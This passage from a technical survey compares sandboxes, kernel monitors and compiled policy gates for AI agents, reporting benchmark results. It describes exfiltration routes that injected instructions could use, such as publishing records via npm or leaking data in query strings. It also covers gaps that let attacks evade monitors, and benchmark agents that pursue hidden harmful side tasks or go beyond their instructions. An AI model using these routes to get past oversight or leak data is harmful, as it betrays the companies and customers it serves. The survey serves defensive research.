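Shortening a policy can also make it broader. If someone deletes the rule's HTTP settings, from `protocol` down to the path, `curl` can send anything to the order server, including requests that change orders. A prototype comparison tool for OpenShell therefore treats an entry without HTTP checks as broader than one with them. When a policy uses a feature that the prototype doesn't yet cover, the check fails closed.

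The prototype compares the proposal with a maximum policy set in advance. This makes it more flexible than Progent's check, which sends every expansion for approval. The agent could start with very little access and receive more automatically, as long as each proposal stayed within the maximum. However, an injected instruction could lead the agent to request everything up to that maximum, so the maximum has to be acceptable even if the agent is hijacked.

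OpenShell also has a command, `openshell policy prove`, that checks whether a single policy lets data leave the sandbox and whether it lets the agent write somewhere despite a read-only rule. For example, a policy might give `gh` read-only access to GitHub but let `git` connect without HTTP checks. If the agent has a token with write access, it can use `git` to upload changes. The command can find this route because it uses a list of what common programs can do and what each credential permits. An error in that list could make the result wrong.

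AWS offers a similar tool for Cedar, with two guarantees. If the tool confirms a property, the property holds in every possible scenario, and if it reports a violation, at least one scenario violates the property. Both guarantees apply only to the rules, so a proof that the agent can only read `/orders/1042` doesn't stop the order server from returning another customer's details at that address.

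### OpenShell's maturity

OpenShell is released under the Apache 2.0 licence. An early description called it alpha software for one developer on one machine, but NVIDIA now advertises a stable release schedule for the 0.1 series. Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell* lists version 0.1.7, from 3 November 2026, whose changes to the audit log break some older log readers. The previous version, released a week earlier, prevented the server that manages the sandboxes from starting without authentication.

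On 10 November, NVIDIA donated OpenShell to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source infrastructure software. Barkley (2026) writes in *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure* that the companies that build OpenShell into their products will now govern it. Barkley also reports that hundreds of organizations have used OpenShell, which indicates interest but doesn't measure how many attacks it stops.

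The foundation accepted OpenShell as a "Sandbox" project, a maturity level unrelated to software sandboxing. CNCF (2026) describes projects at this level as experimental and not yet widely tested in production. Red Hat includes OpenShell in its OpenShift AI 3.5 platform only as a developer preview.

### Smaller languages in Strands Box and Rex

OpenShell lets the agent run ordinary Linux programs, so its rules must apply to what those programs request from the kernel or send over the network. The alternative is to restrict the language in which the agent writes its commands.

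An ordinary shell starts other programs, and each of these can use the kernel to open files or connections. An interpreter that runs the commands itself can deny scripts that direct access to the kernel. A script can then affect the machine only through the operations the interpreter provides, and the interpreter can check each one against the rules before performing it.

Rex, which appeared in May 2026, applies this idea to scripts. The scripts can reach the host machine only through operations that Rex checks against Cedar rules. Strands Box, which AWS announced in October, applies Dogwood rules to a built-in shell and Python, so its rules can also depend on earlier events.

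Suppose the script `close_day.py` reads a file of complaints and then sends twenty refund requests. Codex's rule engine makes one decision, when the agent asks to run the script. An interpreter that checks every operation makes 21, one for the file and one for each request. If someone edits the script to send another refund request, the interpreter checks that request too.

AWS also offers Strands Shell, part of its open-source Strands toolkit for building agents, and presents it as an isolated execution environment for agents. In Strands Agents' *Strands Shell quickstart*, the developer gives the shell access to a single folder and runs a command there. Developers can embed the shell in a Python or JavaScript program, or offer it to an existing agent as an MCP server without writing code. A coding agent that already has a shell could still use that one instead of the restricted one, so the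 developer has to disable the original.

Rex and Strands Box both limit the agent to a smaller language so that the rules can cover more of what it does. This suits the refund agent, which needs only a few operations. It suits a programming agent less well, because that agent has to install packages, compile code and run a project's tests. If the company adds an operation that starts any program, the rules can again check only the program's name and arguments. OpenShell is the better choice for programming work because it can confine programs that nobody has adapted for it.

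OpenShell relies on the Linux kernel, the container system and the proxy, while a restricted language relies on its interpreter. A flaw in the interpreter could let a script reach the machine without a check. Anderson's third requirement, that a monitor be small enough to analyse completely, is easier to meet for a small script language than for a whole operating system, but the interpreter grows as it supports more of Python.

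### Refunds and customer records as network traffic

The refund agent's tool calls look quite different to OpenShell's proxy (the addresses are illustrations):

| What the agent does | What the proxy can check |
|---|---|
| Refunds 150 dollars | `POST` to `payments.example.com/v1/refunds` |
| Refunds 250 dollars | `POST` to `payments.example.com/v1/refunds` |
| Emails a customer | Connection to the company's mail server |
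| Uploads a customer record to an unknown website | Connection to an address with no entry |

The first two rows are identical because the amount is in the body of the request. NVIDIA's schema lets a rule match the method, path and query (the part of a web address after the question mark). If a refund service put the amount in the query, a rule could list the permitted values from 1 to 200, as the Codex rule did. OpenShell is changing quickly, so a company should check whether newer versions can also match the body.

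The refund tool is harder for the proxy to control if it's on an MCP server, because calls to all of the server's tools normally go to one address as `POST` requests. A rule that permits `get_customer` therefore also permits `issue_refund`. MCP's new header with the tool's name would distinguish the two calls, but the rules in NVIDIA's schema don't match headers.

Rule A therefore has to be written as a limit on where the agent can connect. The agent may contact the company's refund server but not the payment provider, and the refund server, or a gateway in front of it, compares the amount with 200. OpenShell is a useful complement to Microsoft's toolkit, which can read the amount but can't stop a program from bypassing it, because OpenShell can block the other routes.

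The payment key belongs on the refund server here too. In NVIDIA's early description, OpenShell passes credentials to the sandbox as environment variables, which any script there could read. According to Agent Security Index, agents never see the real credentials, which would be safer. Even then, an agent that could reach the payment provider through the proxy could pay out 250 dollars without knowing the key.

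Rule B needs amounts too. A Dogwood rule in Strands Box could count the requests to a refund address, but it could add up the amounts only if the recorded events included them.

Rule C becomes a list of permitted destinations. For the last row of the table, this works better than any gate inside the agent program. An injected instruction might have the agent write a script that encrypts a customer record and uploads it. The proxy refuses the connection because the destination isn't on the list, so it doesn't need to detect the record.

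Email is harder to control. The proxy can allow or block the connection to the mail server, but it can't detect whether a message is going to a colleague or a customer, or whether it contains a phone number from the record. The company has to check for these things in the mail server or in a gate that reads the call to `send_email`.

Data can also leak through permitted destinations. NVIDIA's own sample policy lets Node connect to the public npm package registry without HTTP checks so that the agent can download packages, but the same connection can also upload them. An attacker could put their own npm access token in an injected instruction and have the agent publish the customer record as a package. Permitting only `GET` requests would block that upload, but a script could still put a phone number in the path or query of a `GET` request, where an attacker who can read the permitted server's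 logs would find it. To prevent this, the company would have to permit only servers it trusts with customer data, or keep the records out of any sandbox that can reach other servers.

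## ActPlane and Tether: judging a command by its effects on the operating system

OpenShell judges an upload by its destination, so a permitted address can receive any file that the agent can read. ActPlane and Tether also track where a file's contents came from. The structured intent they judge is what a command does to files, processes and the network, so a harmless script name such as `close_day.py` doesn't conceal the script's effects. ActPlane checks each effect in the Linux kernel as it happens. Tether runs the command in a disposable layer over the real files, then decides whether to keep the changes.

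ActPlane, a research project released in June 2026, needs Linux 5.8 or later and administrator rights. Its code is on GitHub, and the project's introduction gives the licence as MIT. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system from November but links to no code, and there seems to be no public repository. The paper therefore provides a design and test results but no reference implementation.

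### How an agent's rule becomes a kernel check

Software projects often give coding agents instructions such as "run the tests before committing". Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, studied the instruction files of 64 popular projects. Of the instructions that software could check, 74% left out something the check would need, such as which command runs the tests. The agent has usually read the project and knows the answer, so ActPlane lets the agent write the rule (an illustration):

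```
source AGENT = exec "codex"

rule tests-before-commit:
  block exec "git" "commit"
    if AGENT unless after exec "pytest" exits 0
    since write "src/**"
  because "Run pytest, fix any failures, then commit."
```

ActPlane compiles the rule into a compact table for an eBPF program, a small program that runs inside the Linux kernel. The kernel puts the label `AGENT` on the Codex process and every process that Codex starts. When `pytest` succeeds with exit code 0, the kernel records that the tests have passed. Any later change to a file in `src` cancels that record. If a labelled process tries to run `git commit` without a valid record, the kernel blocks it, whether the agent typed the command directly or put it in a script earlier.

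Small details change what such a rule enforces. A sample rule in ActPlane's introduction leaves out `exits 0`, so a failed test run would also unlock the commit. If the agent runs the tests as `python -m pytest`, the kernel runs a program called `python`, and the rule above blocks a commit that should go through. That rule also can't detect that the agent deleted the failing test.

Labels also follow data. If a process reads a file of passwords, it gets that file's label, and so does every file it writes afterwards. A rule can then stop any process with the label from connecting to the internet. This resembles FORGE's recursive rule, but ActPlane applies it to files and processes instead of messages.

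An ActPlane rule can block an action, kill the process or only notify the agent. Only `block` is a policy gate in the strict sense, because `kill` acts after the operation, when a file may already be deleted. Blocking depends on a kernel security setting, which ActPlane's loader can check for. Without that setting, ActPlane can only notify or kill.

GPT-5.5 translated all 607 suitable instructions from the 64 projects into rules for about three cents each, and only two needed a second attempt to compile. A rule that compiles may still be wrong, and Zheng and colleagues had people check only 100 of the translations. About two thirds of the clauses in the rules only notify.

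### Rules that the agent can't weaken

An agent that writes its own rules could write useless ones, particularly after a prompt injection. ActPlane therefore separates the agent's rules from those of a higher authority, such as the user or the company. A privileged program loads the company's rules into the kernel before the agent starts, and the agent cannot change them.

While working, the agent can submit new rules to a checker in the kernel. The checker accepts additions that make the policy stricter and rejects anything that would remove or alter an inherited rule. If the company blocks an action unless a certain label is present, the agent cannot create that label itself to satisfy the exception.

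Each set of rules applies to a process and its descendants. A main agent can confine a helper agent to one folder, and the helper can tighten that limit but can't loosen it. If an attacker controls the agent completely, the agent may end up with no rules of its own, but the company's rules still apply. Zheng and colleagues therefore limit their safety promise to the company's rules and treat the agent's rules as an aid for a cooperative agent.

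The company's rules have to describe the right effect. A ban on running `git` doesn't stop an agent that writes its own Git client, because that program has another name, but a ban on writing to the repository's folder would stop both programs.

### Why a refusal should name the rule

When an operating system refuses an action, the program normally gets a short error such as "operation not permitted". An agent may mistake this for a fault and try another route. ActPlane instead returns the text after `because`, which reaches the agent through the hooks in Codex or Claude Code. An agent told to run `pytest` first can then do so.

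Zheng and colleagues measured the difference with 38 rules from 15 of the projects. For each rule they prepared two runs that obeyed it and three that broke it: once directly, once from a script, and once from a file that looked harmless. A violation counted as resolved if the system caught it and made the agent aware of it, so that the agent could try to comply:

| System | Violations resolved, of 114 | Harmless runs disturbed, of 76 |
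|---|---|---|
| A model that reviews each tool call | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns on tool calls | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without reasons | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many violations as the alternatives, for different reasons at each end of that range. The three systems that work on tool calls missed nearly all the violations in harmless-looking files because they could not observe them. ActPlane without reasons, which stands in for an ordinary kernel-level monitor, caught almost as many violations as the full version (86 against 88), but scored only 27 because the agent seldom learned what it had done wrong. The factor of 3.2 is therefore due to the explanations rather than better detection. For a company that only wants to prevent the forbidden action, the two versions would work almost equally well.

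The benchmark also favors ActPlane, since two of its three kinds of violation deliberately bypass the tool layer. ActPlane disturbed almost a quarter of the harmless runs, nearly always because the translated rule was too broad. Most of the misses came from rules that were too narrow. After the rule-writing model revised its rules once using evidence from the 28 unresolved runs, ActPlane resolved 26 of them, but these were the same runs used for the revision.

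In a second test, a model read 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks, each of which required something unsafe, and wrote rules before the agent began. Without ActPlane, the agent did the unsafe thing in 106 tasks, and ActPlane prevented it in 78 of them (74%). ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had handled safely without it. Some of the remaining harm was in chat messages or the wording of a file, and some happened inside another service, such as a change to a database, which the kernel on the agent's machine can't observe.

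The checks add little time. With 32 rules loaded, a replay of an agent's work took 1.9% longer. Compiling the Linux kernel, which starts many processes, took 6.5% longer with 32 rules and at most 8.4% longer with 100. No rule fired in these measurements.

### Tether's trial run

ActPlane has to decide about each operation on the spot. Tether can wait until it has seen more of what the command does. It builds on `try`, a tool from Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, and handles each command in four steps:

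1. Tether runs the command over a temporary file layer. The command can read the real files, but its changes go into a scratch folder.
2. A tracing program records the command's system calls, and a proxy holds each network request before it leaves the machine.
3. Tether translates this record into *abstract actions* and checks them against the policy.
4. If the policy allows them, Tether commits the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards the scratch folder.

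There are eleven abstract actions, including reading, copying and deleting a file, uploading one, and gaining administrator rights. The translation depends on what a process read before it wrote. If it read one file and then overwrote another, Tether records a copy. If it read several, Tether records a combination of them. If it printed what it read, Tether records that the agent has read the file, because printed output goes into the model's input. `cp`, `cat` and a Python script can all copy a file, and Tether records the same abstract action for all three. Fatmi's standard record does the same for tool names, but Tether needs no hand-written table of aliases.

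Tether suits commands that mostly change files. The trial run works less well for network requests, because nobody can take back a request after the server has received it. Tether therefore has to judge each request when the command makes it, based on what the command has done so far. Suppose `close_day.py` pays 19 refunds, notes each one in a file, and then does something forbidden. Discarding the scratch folder would erase the notes but not the payments, so the next run might pay the same customers again.

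### The same upload, allowed and then refused

Tether's labels have an integrity part and a confidentiality part, like those of FIDES, but they belong to files and network addresses as well as to the agent's context. The confidentiality levels are Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret, from lowest to highest. Sistla and colleagues give an example with a rule for uploads to outside addresses:

T ⊔ σ(f) ≤ Public

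Here T is the label of everything the agent has read, σ(f) is the label of the file *f*, and ⊔ takes the higher of the two. The file `data/servers.csv` is Sensitive, and the agent is working on `scratch/report.txt`:

| What the agent does | Label of the agent's context | Label of the report | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads the report to GitHub | Public | Public | Allowed |
| Copies `servers.csv` into the report | Public | Sensitive | Allowed |
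| Uploads the report to GitHub | Public | Sensitive | Refused |

The first and third commands can be identical, so Codex's rule files and OpenShell's network rules would have to treat them alike. In Tether, the copy raised the report's label, so the second upload breaks the rule. The agent's own label stayed Public because `cp` copies data without displaying it. If the agent had printed `servers.csv` first, its context would have become Sensitive, and Tether would have refused outside uploads of any file, including public ones.

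A Dogwood rule can catch the copy too, if the gate records it as an event. But an agent might copy the data to a temporary file and from there to the report, and that takes a second rule. With *m* ways to copy a file and chains of up to *k* copies, the number of patterns is

m + m² + … + mᵏ

If there are three ways to copy, covering every sequence of up to four copy steps takes 120 rules, and a sequence of five steps would match none of them. Tether needs only one rule because each copy inherits the label.

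Tether also keeps the formal analysis that AWS gave up when it added time to Cedar. Sistla and colleagues used Lean, a proof checker, to prove seven properties of the 24-rule policy used in the tests. One is that Secret data never enters the agent's context, however many steps the agent takes. A language model helped write the proofs, but Lean rejects any that contain mistakes. However, the proofs concern abstract actions, so if Tether misses a system call or translates it wrongly, the label is wrong and the proved properties may not hold.

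### Tether against Claude Code's Auto Mode

Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with Auto Mode, a Claude Code feature in which a second model approves or blocks actions for the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the tools' results, which might contain a prompt injection. Auto Mode isn't a policy gate, but many people now rely on it because, according to Anthropic's documentation, it is the default mode in recent versions of Claude Code.

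The tests replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. In the harmless runs, an agent did ordinary programming or administration work. In the attack runs, it also pursued a harmful side task:

| Monitor | Attack runs blocked, of 344 | Harmless runs stopped, of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
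| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

When Auto Mode received Tether's policy as text, it raised fewer false alarms than Tether but missed more attacks, because the model sometimes allowed connections to addresses that the policy didn't list. Neither version of Auto Mode caught attacks hidden inside scripts. Auto Mode could also give different verdicts on the same run.

The gap in false alarms comes mostly from one benchmark, MonitoringBenchHonest, where Auto Mode with its default rules stopped 35.3% of harmless runs and Tether stopped 2.3%. On LinuxArena, which supplied most of the harmless runs, Auto Mode stopped 5.7% and Tether 5.0%.

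In an early test by Anthropic, Auto Mode blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 harmless actions. That rate is per action, whereas Sistla and colleagues count whole runs. If each action had an independent 0.4% chance of a false alarm, a run of 25 actions would have an almost 10% chance of at least one. In the same test, Auto Mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later experiment, in which Auto Mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands while 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6%. Sistla and colleagues ran an open-source implementation with Claude Sonnet 5, so the current product may perform differently.

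### Which runs the test left out

The perfect score covers only attacks that Tether is built to model. Sistla and colleagues first removed runs they couldn't replay, such as those that needed an outside service they couldn't imitate. Of the rest, they kept only those in which every action ran in the foreground, left a complete trace and could be expressed in Tether's terms. This excluded runs with background processes or database queries, both of which an attacker could use.

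They also excluded attacks that can be recognized only by reading the content. If an agent with permission to edit a program adds a back door, the system calls are the same as for an honest improvement. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% of those in LinuxArena need this kind of judgment, which no monitor with fixed rules about effects can supply. They suggest adding a language model for such cases, but the guarantee would then be no more reliable than the model.

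For background processes and databases, Tether can apply a stricter policy that blocks them or asks the user. This would cover another 36.3% and 71.5% of the runs, but a company whose agents use a database every day would find that policy hard to work under.

A language model repeatedly revised the policy after trials on benchmark runs, until the policy no longer blocked too much harmless work. The team also set each task's labels and permitted addresses from the task's description, but not from the descriptions of the attacks. A company writing its first policy for unfamiliar work should therefore expect a false-alarm rate above 4.7%. Separate adversarial testing exposed gaps in Tether's tracing, which the team then fixed.

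### Where the false alarms come from

Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether stopped, 50 involved changes to protected files such as the system's list of user accounts. Installing a software package can change these files. Another seven runs contacted addresses that the task hadn't mentioned. Sistla and colleagues consider these refusals correct under the policy, but a version that asked the user could let the work continue.

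The other 17 show a limit of the method. An agent that searches a whole disk for a word, with a command such as `grep -r`, opens every file on it, including secret ones. The output may contain nothing from the secret files, but system calls show only that the program read them, so Tether assumes that the agent now has their contents and blocks what comes next. This is *over-approximation*: when Tether can't determine which data influenced a result, it assumes that all of it did. Assuming that none of it did would be worse, because the monitor would miss real leaks.

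ActPlane makes the same assumption. Its labels never expire, so a long-lived process gradually loses permissions. Zheng and colleagues suggest starting a fresh process to clear the labels, but they also say that a new process inherits its parent's labels, so anyone who relies on this remedy should test it first.

A 4.7% rate is a bigger burden than it sounds because attacks are rare. If one run in a thousand were an attack, Tether would stop about 46 harmless runs for each harmful one.

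Tether is a prototype, and its tracing program noticeably slowed the experiments, though the paper gives no figure for the delay. It decrypts secure web traffic only for the imitation services in the tests, so a company would have to add a decrypting proxy like OpenShell's.

### Refunds and records as system effects

Neither system can enforce rules A and B, because neither rule language can compare amounts or add them up. Tether's proxy can record the body of an unencrypted request, including the amount, but its policies compare only labels, names and addresses. Sistla and colleagues mention counts and rate limits as future work.

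Rule C is a better match, particularly if the agent can run scripts. The company could label its customer database as Sensitive and treat the mail server as an outside address, since mail may go anywhere from there. A script that reads a record, compresses it and uploads the result would then fail under Tether, whatever its name and however many files the data passes through.

Ordinary replies to customers are harder, because once the agent has displayed a record, Tether enforces only the crude version of rule C and refuses every email to a customer. The agent could keep its context Public by saving the record to a file without displaying it, much as FIDES hides text in a variable. But the agent also needs the customer's address, and a program that reads it from that file passes the Sensitive label to the email. The company would have to provide the address separately, in a Public file or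 from a Public source, before the agent could email any customer.

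## ToolGuard and NOMOS: gates compiled from written company policies

The gates described so far need a precise rule, such as `amount <= 200`. Companies usually start with prose. The refund agent's rules might come from a support manual like this (an illustration):

> Agents may refund up to $200. They may not refund more than $500 a day. Customer records stay inside the company.

Someone has to decide what this means before a gate can enforce it. The 200 dollars might apply to each refund or to each order. A day might mean the past 24 hours or a calendar day. The last sentence leaves open whether the agent may read a customer's own phone number back to that customer.

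ToolGuard, from IBM, and NOMOS, from the company Corners, use a language model to translate a company's written policy into checks, which ordinary code then applies to each tool call. Progent also uses a model to write rules, but for one task at a time and from the user's request. Because ToolGuard and NOMOS start from the company's policy, their rules change only when the policy does, and people can review them before the agent starts work.

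### How τ-bench scores an agent

Most tests of these systems use τ-bench or its successor, τ²-bench. The agent works in customer service for an airline or a shop. It has a written policy and tools that read or change a database, and another model simulates the customer it talks to. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that some tasks require a change to the database and others require a refusal. The scorer compares the final database with the correct one, and in τ²-bench it can also check what the agent told the customer. τ²-bench adds a telecom company, whose customers have their own tools that the agent can't call.

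Because an agent may succeed once and fail the next time, testers run each task several times. If *c* of *n* tries succeed, the score for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries from n. This estimates the chance that k tries in a row all succeed. A task that succeeds in four of five tries scores 80% for k = 1, 60% for k = 2 and zero for k = 5.

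The airline's tools enforce little of its policy. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out two warnings in the policy document that the booking system doesn't check the cancellation rules. The agent can therefore cancel a ticket against the rules without getting an error. The shop's tools check many of their own conditions, so a gate has less to check.

### ToolGuard writes the tests first

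Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, describe a process with two stages. In the first, a model goes through the policy for each tool. It lists the rules that apply, looks for any it missed, splits compound rules and merges duplicates. It sets aside rules that no check could settle before the call, with an explanation for the reviewer. For each remaining rule, it records the source sentences and writes examples of calls that obey or break the rule. The result for rule A might look like this (an illustration):

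```json
{
  "name": "Refund limit",
  "description": "A refund may not exceed 200 dollars.",
  "references": ["Agents may refund up to $200."],
  "compliance_examples": ["The agent refunds $150 for a kettle."],
  "violation_examples": ["The agent refunds $250 for a kettle."]
}
```

In the second stage, a model turns each example into a test and then writes a Python function that should pass the tests. ToolGuard runs the function, returns any errors to the model and repeats this until every test passes or the attempts run out. The finished guard might be (an illustration with simplified names):

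```python
def guard_issue_refund(args, history, api):
    if args.amount > 200:
        raise PolicyViolation("Refunds above 200 dollars are not allowed.")
```

The guard runs just before the tool. It receives the call's arguments and the conversation, and it can call read-only tools, such as one that looks up what the customer paid. If it blocks the call, the agent gets an explanation and can change its plan. Some policies require the customer's consent, which is hard for fixed code to recognize in a free-form chat. A company should check that the generated guard doesn't use a model to make the decision.

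The tests catch many coding mistakes, but a guard with a limit of 240 dollars would pass both tests above. They can't catch a misreading of the manual, because the tests and the code come from the same interpretation. If the manual meant 200 dollars per order and the model took it to mean 200 per refund, every test would pass, and the agent could refund 200 dollars twice for one order. According to PyPI's *Policy adherence code generation for guarding AI agent tools*, the developers kept the two stages separate so that a person can correct the examples before the model writes any code.

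That review matters because the first stage misses relevant passages. On the airline policy, GPT-4o found 77% of the passages that applied to each tool, and 88% of the passages it chose were correct. Irrelevant text in the document made the results worse. Zwerdling and colleagues also wrote 61 tests for the six tools that change data. Guards that GPT-4.1 wrote from a human-made list of rules passed 82% of these tests on average, and guards from a model-made list passed 75%.

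In 22 airline tasks where the customer asks for something forbidden, even these imperfect guards raised the success rate from 45.0% to 68.5% and the chance of ten successes in a row from 22.7% to 50.0%. Reminding the agent of the policy before each action raised the chance of ten in a row only to 27.3%. The guards can't catch an agent that fails to act when it should, such as one that refuses a cancellation the customer is entitled to.

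ToolGuard's code is public: the paper's repository is `IBM/tool_guard` on GitHub, and the later Python package comes from `AgentToolkit/toolguard`. Yu and colleagues note that the release lacks the 61 tests and the program that ran the agents, so outsiders can't fully repeat the experiment. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* describes a component that builds ToolGuard into Langflow, an open-source framework for agents. The component can generate new guards or reuse existing ones.

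### NOMOS compiles rules as data

A NOMOS rule isn't a program. It names the tools it applies to and one condition from a fixed list, and it keeps the policy sentence it came from. A *forbidden* rule blocks a call while the condition is true, and a *precondition* blocks it until the condition becomes true. Rule A might look like this (an illustration with an invented condition):

```
type:       FORBIDDEN
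tools:      issue_refund
condition:  refund_over_200
clause:     "Agents may refund up to $200."
```

People must write the code for each condition before a policy can use it, which takes work. The three τ²-bench domains needed 34 conditions.

The compiler first splits the policy into clauses. A model then proposes rules for each clause five times. The model can only complete the phrase "block when", and ordinary code works out whether the result is a forbidden rule or a precondition. In an earlier version, the model wrote rules more freely, and they sometimes blocked exactly what the policy allowed. The compiler then checks each proposed rule, keeps those that appear in most of the five attempts, and writes the rule file.

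The checks compare the names in a rule with the tools' schemas and with two small tables that people prepare. They found these defects among the proposals:

| Defect | Example | Airline, of 79 | Retail, of 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | No action before authentication, not even the lookup that authenticates the customer | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands approval for reading | The customer must confirm before the agent checks a flight's status | 5 | 0 |
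| The condition uses an argument that the tool lacks | An insurance condition on the tool that changes flights | 8 | 1 |
| Nothing can satisfy the condition | Authentication where no tool can authenticate anyone | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool and the compiler can't narrow it | A compensation rule on all tools | 11 | 2 |

NOMOS repaired or rejected these and merged the duplicates, which left 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules. Yu and colleagues also compiled a similar set of proposals with the checks switched off. Of the resulting rules, 8 of the 14 for airlines and 3 of the 5 for retail could never work. A more capable model made two of the same kinds of mistake, so a better model doesn't remove the need for the checks. However, the checks look for deadlocks within each rule but not between rules, so two rules that each block the other's remedy can still get through.

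While the agent works, the gate bases its decisions on a store of facts taken only from fields in real tool results and from the user's own messages. If the refund agent claims that a supervisor approved a payment, that claim never enters the store. This makes the gate much harder to manipulate than one that reads the agent's reasons, such as the one Sato proposes. The customer's confirmation expires after one use, so the agent has to ask again before making a second change.

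When a fact is missing, a precondition blocks the call, while a forbidden rule lets it through. The compiler therefore uses preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorization.

### When the compiler misreads the policy

A rule can pass all these checks and still misstate the policy. The telecom policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one.

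NOMOS caught this by replaying the rules on recorded conversations from an agent without a gate. It flags a rule that would block at least 90% of a tool's calls in successful conversations, and this one would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. The replay requires no new tests and no model, but the company needs plenty of recorded conversations.

The replay misses smaller errors, which stay below the 90% line. For example, the airline policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but allows cabin upgrades, and the compiled rule blocked both. The replay also can't find rules that are too weak, because they block too little. In a test with travel tasks, the policy required the user to have asked for the specific calendar event, but the compiled rule checked only whether the user had asked for some change. This gap let an injected instruction add a hotel booking to the calendar.

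In other cases, the policy is unclear. The airline agent must get the customer's confirmation before making changes, but one "yes" might cover a whole list of changes or only the first. Yu and colleagues chose the strict reading. An unprotected agent broke the airline policy in 66.3% of its changes under that reading, compared with 36.8% under the looser one.

NOMOS reduced violations under either reading, to 2.6% for the airline. For the shop, violations under the strict reading fell from 30.8% without the gate to 6.9% with it. The agent was again Gemma 4 26B, and the team counted violations with a separate set of hand-written rules. About half of the shop's remaining violations concerned two clauses that the compiler had not turned into rules.

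On AgentDojo's banking tasks, where 5.6% of attacks got past Progent, NOMOS stopped every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 cases it allowed diverted payments to people the user had paid before. On the Slack tasks, the share completed without attacks fell from 90.5% to 14.3%, because the rules block messages and invitations to anyone the user didn't name, and many of these tasks require the agent to find the recipient in what it reads. AgentDojo has no written policies, so the NOMOS team wrote its own, partly with these tasks in mind.

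Yu and colleagues describe a package of rules, reports and audit data, but there seems to be no public repository, so NOMOS isn't yet a reference implementation.

### Policies compiled to Cedar

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) translate an agent's instructions and policy documents into Cedar, the AWS language for rules about single requests. One model writes the rules. Cedar's own tools then check for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect, and a second model compares the rules with the original text. The second model might notice a misreading, which NOMOS's structural checks can't do, but it can also make the same mistake as the first. The team tested the rules on recorded runs of a medical-records agent. Its policy had 88 rules, of which earlier researchers had coded 23 by hand. In ordinary tasks that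 already had the hand-coded protections, the Cedar rules blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. Mondl and colleagues take this as evidence of broader coverage, but the test didn't measure whether the agent could still do its job, and a gate that blocked every change would have scored even higher. Some of the rules also came from the earlier researchers' code rather than the policy text. The enforcement program is public on GitHub as `sondera-ai/sondera-harness-python`.

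### LEANGUARD's proofs and results

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean, the proof checker that also verified Tether's policy. A model drafts the rules from the written policy, and people review and correct them. Encoding the τ²-bench policies took 45 rules and 583 lines. The rules can refer to the current database and to earlier events, for example to require that the agent looked up an order before changing it. A proof guarantees that the gate's decisions match the formal meaning of the rules, but not that the rules match the written policy. If a rule needs data that is missing or malformed, the gate blocks the call.

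The team ran 278 τ²-bench tasks with each of five Qwen models. Without the gate, the agents made at least 33 database changes that the Lean rules forbid, and probably more, because the team couldn't check the customers' consent in the recordings of these runs. With the gate, they made none, which follows from the design, since the same rules decided which calls could run and which counted as forbidden. Progent, which takes its permissions from the user's request, didn't reduce violations of these rules in the same tests.

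The effect on task success depended on what the agent learned from a refusal:

| Condition | Tasks completed | Difference from no gate |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 72.7% | |
| Refusal without a reason | 68.9% | −3.8 points (p = 0.007) |
| Refusal with the broken rule and a hint | 70.9% | −1.8 points (p = 0.21) |

With feedback, the average change in success was not statistically significant, though a small loss remains possible. Success fell by 7.9 points in retail but rose by about 2.5 points in the other two domains. A retail rule that is stricter than the benchmark's policy stopped 158 calls, which may explain the drop.

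Sankar and colleagues also used Lean to search for a small change that would make a refused call acceptable, such as sending a refund to the original payment method. The search found one for 88 of the 252 refusals that changing the arguments could fix. It ran only on recordings, so no agent has used it yet. The paper links to a LeanGuard project, where a company should check which code is public and under what licence.

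### Whether gates help agents finish their tasks

Two other studies of τ²-bench seem to disagree about whether gates help. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) found that four small hand-written gates made an airline agent much more successful. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) found no significant benefit from gates in either the airline or the retail tasks.

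| | Reddy and colleagues | Im |
|---|---|---|
| What the gate does | Ordinary code checks the call against the database | A model checks the call against a digest of the conversation |
| After a refusal | The agent gets the reason and continues | The agent may correct the call twice, and then the episode ends |
| Tasks | 50 airline | 50 airline, 40 retail |
| Agents | GPT-4o mini, and a smaller test with GPT-5.2 | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini |
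| Runs | 250 with gates and 250 without, then 750 of each | 2,160 across four conditions |
| Main result | Success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% | No significant change in forbidden writes or in correct decisions to write |

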